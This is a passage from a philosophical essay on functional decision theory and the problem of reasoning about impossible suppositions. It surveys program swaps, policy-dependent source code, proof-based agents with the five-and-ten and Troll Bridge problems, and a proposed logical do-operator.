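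The second model needs a direction of explanation. An engineer can confirm that the register explains the display, and not the reverse, by overwriting each in turn. It is much less clear whether 6288 + 1048 = 7336 explains 7336 − 1048 = 6288, or the reverse, or neither. *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation* (Gijsbers 2017) adapts the interventionist theory of causation to mathematics, and on this theory the asymmetry of mathematical explanations is in a sense subjective. If so, two people could disagree about whether the subtraction would also have a different result if the sum did, without either being mistaken.

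Kasirzadeh rejects accounts that depend on what a person considers possible, because a good explanation shouldn't be true for one person and false for another. She allows that they may show which counterpossibles someone finds acceptable. That might be enough for a decision theorist, since an agent's choice depends on her own beliefs. But the agent would still want to know whether those beliefs helped predict what is in the box.

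Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on the argument that if agents who use a certain graph end up rich, we have a reason to use it, even if we can't say what makes its arrows correct. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might use standard machine-learning methods to learn which graphs or rankings of worlds earn them the most across typical problems, though he would prefer an account of how agents should assess the probability of a counterpossible.

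Schwarz doubts that FDT agents are so successful. In one of his cases, an agent is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he is miserable as a result. A CDT agent in his position holds his own existence fixed, has no children and lives much better.

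Schwarz also points out that we can get some of FDT's benefits by changing what agents care about. Suppose that each twin in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's winnings as much as her own. If her twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 to her and defecting $1,001,000. If her twin defects, the values are $1,001,000 and $2,000. Cooperating is better either way, so a CDT agent with these values cooperates without supposing anything impossible. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situations like it practically never arise.

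Even if FDT agents do get rich, their success is little evidence that the counterpossibles they use are correct. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent takes one box because she calculates from her graph that one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. She would make the same choice and win the same amount if two-boxing came out at $500,000 or $0 on her graph. As long as she never takes both boxes, she can't learn from her winnings which value for two-boxing is correct.

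## Possible suppositions that could replace the impossible one

A machine can run a different program, and someone who hasn't finished a calculation can be unsure of its result, even though addition can't give a different sum. If an FDT agent could compare her options using possibilities like these, she might still value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000 without supposing anything false about mathematics. Decision theorists have tried supposing a change of program, proving conditionals before the agent knows her own output, and looking for causal relations among mathematical facts that a reasoner hasn't worked out yet.

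### Two readings of "the agent's algorithm"

"If the mayor were taller" can mean that the woman who is now mayor has grown, or that the town has elected somebody taller. Kocurek finds the same ambiguity in "if the agent's algorithm returned 'both boxes'". On the *de re* reading, "the agent's algorithm" refers to the function she actually runs, and we suppose that this function has a different value. Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT this way. On the *de dicto* reading, the phrase refers to whichever function she runs in the imagined situation, so we only have to suppose that she runs a different function, which is possible.

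Kocurek thinks the de dicto reading is arguably enough to produce FDT's best-known verdicts. An agent who uses it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and stays in Damascus, because the predictor and Death respond to whatever algorithm she has. She also ignores correlations like Cheryl's, since running a different algorithm wouldn't change anyone's potassium level.

The two readings coincide for an agent who is certain that she would still be running the same function if it had returned something else. Kocurek calls this condition *Counterfactual Robustness*. If she holds her function fixed, supposing that her algorithm, whatever it is, returns "both boxes" commits her to supposing that *this* function does. Few people know which function they run, but Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has had years of therapy or a series of brain scans, a decision theorist who is sure she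 would follow her theory whatever it recommended, and an artificial agent with access to its source code.

Access to source code isn't enough, though. A program can correctly identify the function it runs and still infer that it would have been running a different function if it had acted differently.

### Swapping the program before or after the scan

An engineer can carry out the de dicto supposition by installing a different program. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's program at noon and the agent chooses at one o'clock. The result depends on when the engineer does her work:

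| Time of the swap | Chance that box B is full | Program that takes one box | Program that takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00, before the scan | 0.99 for the one-boxing program, 0.01 for the other | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 12:30, after the scan | p, whichever program she installs | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The first row contains FDT's figures and the second contains CDT's. Every step in both rows is an ordinary physical event, so the counterfactual "if the agent had been running a one-boxing program since eleven, she would probably have won the million" is legitimate.

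Defenders of CDT accept the first row too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast, because that would cause the box to be full. The dispute is about what the agent should do at one o'clock, after the scan.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant, FDT′, in which the agent instead supposes that she uses a different decision function. She works out how well she would do with each of a set of other functions, then makes the choice that the best one would make. Let d be her actual function, which carries out this search, and let f be one of the alternatives. The predictor has scanned d. If the agent only imagines running f from now on, the forecast stays the same, so the best alternative takes both boxes. To make the forecast change, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved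 like f. That again requires her to know how a forecast of d would differ if d behaved differently, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT′ does not avoid the difficulty.

Their argument works for a swap at half past twelve but not for a swap at eleven. With the earlier swap, the predictor scans f and predicts its output correctly, while d keeps all its values. The agent can suppose this without contradiction even at one o'clock. But she still needs a reason to judge her present choice by imagining that f was installed two hours ago, and CDT's defenders will say there is none.

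The twin dilemma shows another limit of swapping programs. If both computers copy their program from the same disk, an engineer who edits the disk beforehand changes both twins, and each wins $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. But if two species on opposite sides of the universe wrote the same program independently, no single edit changes both machines. If the agent supposes only that *her* program is different, her twin's choice stays the same, and she gets $1,000 less by cooperating than by defecting. The same happens to MacDermott and colleagues' agent who sets her decision rule in a purely physical graph. To reach FDT's verdict, the agent must hold fixed that her twin runs whatever program she runs, and the swap gives her no reason to hold that fixed instead of the twin's actual program.

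### A robot that reads its own source code

Jessica Taylor's idea of *policy-dependent source code* gives the agent a different past as well as a different program. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A, then takes action X rather than Y, although both seem possible when it chooses. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. This raises the question of what the robot was considering when it considered Y, since a world in which A returns Y on those observations would be impossible.

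Taylor's answer is that the robot was wrong about what would have stayed the same. A *policy* is a function that gives an act for every possible history of observations, and source code is one way of writing a policy down. The same code can't produce two policies. If the robot had been disposed to take Y on learning that its code was A, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too, such as B, and it would never have learned that its code was A.

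This supposition contains no contradiction, but it requires a different past. The programmers must have written program B, and something must have led them to do so, such as a different random event or a different initial state of the universe. The supposition also violates the usual assumption that what an agent sees depends only on what she has already done. In the version of Newcomb's problem where box B is transparent, it leads naturally to FDT's advice. An agent who sees the million and imagines taking both boxes must imagine having been a two-boxing program all along, in which case she would probably have seen an empty box.

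Abram Demski objects that worlds with another program may differ from ours in misleading ways. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path, which has always paid $10, and a right path, which pays $5. After a hundred rounds of going left, it considers going right. It has to imagine a program that would go right *despite* that history. Who would write such a program? Perhaps mostly programmers in worlds where the right path often pays well. If the right path pays $100 in a fifth of those worlds and $5 in the rest, the agent values it at

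0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $5 = $24.

So it goes right and collects $5. The generous worlds are irrelevant to its choice, just as the news about potassium is irrelevant to whether Cheryl should eat the banana. Taylor also expects her approach to have a lot in common with EDT.

Demski adds that learning may not fix the problem. He considers a series of programs with built-in exceptions, where program N goes right if it has played at least N rounds and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. If about a tenth of these programs belong to very rich worlds, the agent will probably come across one by the time N is about 10. Whenever it has gone left more than 90% of the time, it is then inclined to go right again, so it would average 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50 a round instead of $10. Demski says he is guessing how such an agent would reason, because Taylor hasn't specified a full procedure.

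Taylor replies that the impossible alternative is stranger still. It is easy to imagine an agent that goes right because it isn't purely trying to maximise its money, and much harder to imagine a perfect maximiser of money that picks $5 over $10. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a possible world can be easy to imagine and still be a bad guide to what the right path pays here.

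A better reply is to change the program as little as possible. The agent could imagine a program A′ that is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation, with the rest of the world unchanged. An engineer could install A′, and because *she* chose it, its presence isn't evidence of how generous the right path is. But the exception may have consequences. If a predictor refuses to reward any program that contains a special case, A′ will lose the million whichever box it takes, while a program that reached the same choice by a general rule would not. The supposition "if the agent's program had returned 'one box'" therefore has no definite consequence until someone specifies the program.

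### Conditionals that an agent can prove

An agent who hasn't finished deliberating doesn't know her output, and she can ask what follows from each possible output without changing her program. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, while trying to formalise Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT).

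Their first attempt used a graph with a variable for the algorithm's output, as FDT later did. They found two obstacles. The agent needs a way to recognise her own algorithm when a machine runs it in another programming language or in disguised form. She also needs to know how a change in one algorithm's output affects algorithms that merely resemble it. In their version of the twin dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite 20% of the time. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. But to calculate these values, she must first work out that the opponent's choice depends on her algorithm and on a separate source of chance.

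Their other attempt does without a graph. It treats the whole environment as a program, E, which contains the agent's program, A, and returns an outcome. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic of sentences of the form

if A returns a, then E returns o.

These are *material conditionals*, the simplest kind in logic. A material conditional is false only if its if-part is true and its then-part is false, so it makes no claim about what would happen in any situation except the actual one. The search starts with the best outcome, looks for an action that provably leads to it, and takes the first such action it finds. If no action provably leads to that outcome, the search moves on to the next best. Against an exact twin, it goes as follows:

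| Outcome sought | Proof that cooperating leads to it? | Proof that defecting leads to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no |
| 2 | yes, so the agent cooperates | (not reached) |

Nobody has to list the copies of A first, because a proof about what E returns will account for any copy in E, even one in an obscure place. This is an advantage over the engineer's method, which required deciding which machines to overwrite.

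This kind of reasoning doesn't correspond to any physical intervention, and it doesn't need to. The agent can prove that *if A returns "defect", the outcome is 1*, because both machines run A. If an engineer overwrites one machine's "cooperate" with "defect", that machine's owner gets 3. The two results are consistent because A still returns "cooperate" in the second case, and the engineer has only changed what one machine sends.

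The algorithm defines a good choice, but a computer could not carry it out, because no program can determine in general whether a proof exists. It also doesn't help in an environment so complicated, or so dependent on chance, that no action provably leads to a particular outcome.

### The five-and-ten problem

Searching for proofs about one's own choice can go badly wrong. Imagine an agent that must take either $5 or $10 and will get whatever it takes. It knows its own program, which looks sensible enough. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If there is such a proof, it takes $5. Otherwise, it takes $10. (We can let the search cover every possible proof.)

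Let P be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The search finds it. Since $5 is more than nothing, the agent takes $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of P has a false if-part and is also true.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent knows its own program, so it can carry out this reasoning itself. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that, if a sentence is provable, it is true, then the system can prove the sentence. P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes $5.

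Nothing in its reasoning is false. "If I take $10, I get nothing" is a true material conditional, but only because the agent takes $5, which it does because it has proved P. Researchers call conditionals like this *spurious*. An EDT agent who is certain that she will take $1 gets stuck in a similar way, but this agent didn't start out certain of anything and reached its choice by reasoning.

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm avoids the trap by looking for proofs of the best outcome first. Suppose it starts by looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to $10. The agent can also prove that taking $5 leads to $5, so such a proof could exist only if the agent could prove that it won't take $5. But the agent would then take $5 because of the proof, and arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof. The algorithm then tries the other action,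 finds a proof that taking $10 leads to $10, and takes $10. Soares and Fallenstein credit Benson-Tilsen with the general result that an agent that uses the algorithm on itself gets the best outcome that any action provably leads to.

The algorithm can still fail when it assesses *another* agent. In the paper's example, the choices High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent being assessed is a program that always returns Low. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the search tries Med before High, it selects Med as the best choice. The same problem arises for an engineer who asks what a machine would have achieved with another output, whenever she can work out its actual output, and for anyone who asks what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337.

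Another repair is the *chicken rule*, which makes an agent take any action that it proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, this breaks the argument at line 2. The agent can prove that taking $10 gets it $10. If it also proved P, it could prove that it won't take $10, and the rule would then make it take $10. A proof of P would therefore no longer make P true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

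The chicken rule fails, however, in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent can cross a bridge to gain $10 or stay where it is and gain nothing. A troll will blow up the bridge, which costs the agent $10, if the agent crosses *and* its proof system is inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing costs $10. It would then cross only if the chicken rule made it, which happens only when it has proved that it won't cross. Its system would therefore be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would cost $10. By Löb's theorem again, the agent can prove that crossing costs $10. It therefore stays where it is, even though its system is consistent and the bridge is safe.

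Even legitimate conditionals of this kind stop being useful once the agent knows that it has taken one box. Every material conditional about taking both is then true, including one in which it gets the million and one in which it gets nothing, so neither the agent nor a better-informed observer can use them to judge whether it chose well. Soares and Fallenstein give an example of a supposition that seems to remain useful even when it is known to be false. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If P equalled NP, the Internet's encryption would fail, and this seems sensible to say even after somebody proves that P doesn't equal NP. Material conditionals can't explain why it is better than saying that the encryption would be fine. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that reasoning about implications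 is the right way to formalise such suppositions, and they leave open whether any satisfactory general method exists.

### A logical do-operator

In *Operationalizing FDT*, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, Vivek Hebbar returns to a graph of logical facts and tries to define more precisely what it means to set one of its variables.

His main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take her to town only if he foresees that she will pay him once they arrive. In Hebbar's version, the rescue is worth 1,000 to her, payment costs her 1, and the driver's predictions are always correct. The puzzle is whether she should pay now that she is safely in town.

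In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so nobody has observed it when she acts. In a logical graph, "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", and the agent can see that she is in town. A logical version of do therefore has to specify what happens to that observation. It also has to specify whether to cut the arrows *into* the variable for her action, as the ordinary do does. This leads to four versions:

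| Arrows into the action | Downstream observations | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Does she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut | kept | 999 | 1,000 | no |
| left in place (this is EDT) | kept | 999 | 1,000 | no |
| cut | forgotten | 999 | 0 | yes |
| left in place | forgotten | 999 | 0 | yes |

An agent who keeps the observation treats the rescue as settled and refuses to pay. If she forgets the observation, the rescue depends on her choice again. So FDT can recommend paying without an earlier commitment only if the agent forgets. Hebbar's own best guess at FDT has her forget, but he leaves open whether she should instead pay only because of a commitment.

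The two versions that forget give different advice in a case of blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't upstream of her death. If the operator leaves the incoming arrows in place, burning the $10 is evidence that she won't die soon, so she burns it. If the operator cuts them, her death doesn't depend on what she does with the money, so she keeps it. Hebbar is unsure which version is better, though he also doubts that anyone could learn that exactly one of the two events will happen without some logical connection between them.

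Hebbar wants a logical operator partly because of a problem with three simulations of one deterministic agent. Each can press a button or do nothing. If at least two press it, the agent gets $1,000, and every press costs $1. If the agent supposes that all three press together, pressing is worth $997. A CDT agent who expects the other two to do nothing expects only to lose $1 by pressing. In a variant, pressing is free unless *exactly one* simulation presses, which incurs a $1 penalty. Three identical deterministic simulations can't incur that penalty, but it still deters the CDT agent. Hebbar grants that FDT considers impossible cases too, but finds the case where only one simulation presses much less reasonable.

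Letting one choice count for several copies can lead to double counting, which he illustrates with the Sleeping Beauty problem. A coin toss determines whether Beauty wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and she can't remember an earlier waking. Suppose that on each waking she may accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she treats waking as evidence for tails, she gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she also reasons that her choice settles both bets if the coin landed tails, she values accepting at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents. This counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. The policy of accepting loses 50 cents on average, because she wins $2 half the time and loses $3 the other half.

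To prevent this, Hebbar has the agent never update her probabilities on what she observes, though she may still update on arguments she works out. She must then treat a sum she does in her head differently from the same sum on a calculator's display. He calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" but doesn't know a better one.

### Inferring arrows between mathematical facts

All four versions of the operator need a graph. Hebbar hopes to draw its arrows between logical facts the way statisticians infer causal arrows from data, by checking which facts are *conditionally independent*. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one gives us no information about the other.

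In Yudkowsky's example, calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune compute the same product, and seeing the Mongolian screen helps you predict the Neptunian one only until you know the product. This fits a graph with an arrow from the product to each screen, but also a chain with arrows from the Mongolian screen to the product and from the product to the Neptunian screen. Hebbar concedes that one pattern of dependence can fit several graphs, but he expects that when a graph is rich enough, some further dependence will usually show which arrows are wrong.

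That seems right for the calculators. We can add a variable for whether a cosmic ray has struck the Mongolian machine. Learning only that a ray struck would teach you nothing about the product. But once you have seen the screen, it would matter a lot, because a ray would make the number less trustworthy. This pattern rules out the chain, in which anything that affected the Mongolian screen would also affect the product.

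The method works less well between two mathematical facts. A cosmic ray can't make 6288 + 1048 = 7336 false while leaving 7336 − 1048 = 6288 true. Anyone who knows that subtraction undoes addition will treat the two facts as equivalent, so they are perfectly correlated, and the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant criticizes the usual method of inferring causes from statistics more generally. He says that starting from a given collection of variables hides a lot of the work, and that the method handles deterministic relations poorly, which is a problem here because mathematical facts have only deterministic relations to one another.

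A further difficulty is that this kind of evidence disappears once we know the answers. A fact with probability 1 is independent of everything else, so a reasoner who has done all the sums finds no dependence anywhere. Hebbar suggests three ways around this:

- The agent could return to an earlier state of her beliefs, before she knew the facts in question. He has no specific method for this, but suggests that one might literally restore a past state or erase particular arguments.
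- She could use a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it runs. Its probabilities at an early stage could stand in for her ignorance.
- She could compare the lengths of proofs. Two facts depend on each other, on this proposal, if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less than proving each separately. For example, if separate proofs take 100 and 120 lines and a joint proof takes 150, they share 70. Hebbar would extend this to informal arguments, since people are often confident of things that they can't prove.

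Comparing proofs works even when we know all the facts. But having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove, so this measure can't represent one fact counting against another. Shared length is also the same in both directions, so any arrow would have to come from patterns among three or more facts.

In Hebbar's method, the agent starts by guessing the graph intuitively. She then checks whether the facts are independent where the graph implies they should be, and revises the graph until they are. Hebbar says a proper formalisation would eliminate the guess. Until someone produces one, the agent has to rely on intuition to draw the arrows, and the tests catch only some of her mistakes.

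Returning to an earlier state of belief at least replaces the impossible supposition with a possible one. An engineer could restore a machine's memory to its state before it did a sum. The machine would then be unsure of the result, and could assume either answer and reason from there. Its conclusions would depend on what else it knew at that stage. Suppose two reasoners assume that the sum is 7337 and predict the colour of machine A's light. One knows that subtracting 1048 undoes adding it, but has worked out neither 6288 + 1048 nor 7337 − 1048, so she predicts green. The other has worked out that 7337 − 1048 is 6289 but hasn't noticed the connection between the two operations, so she predicts red. If either learns what the other knows, she can deduce that the sum isn't 7337 and can no longer assume that it is.
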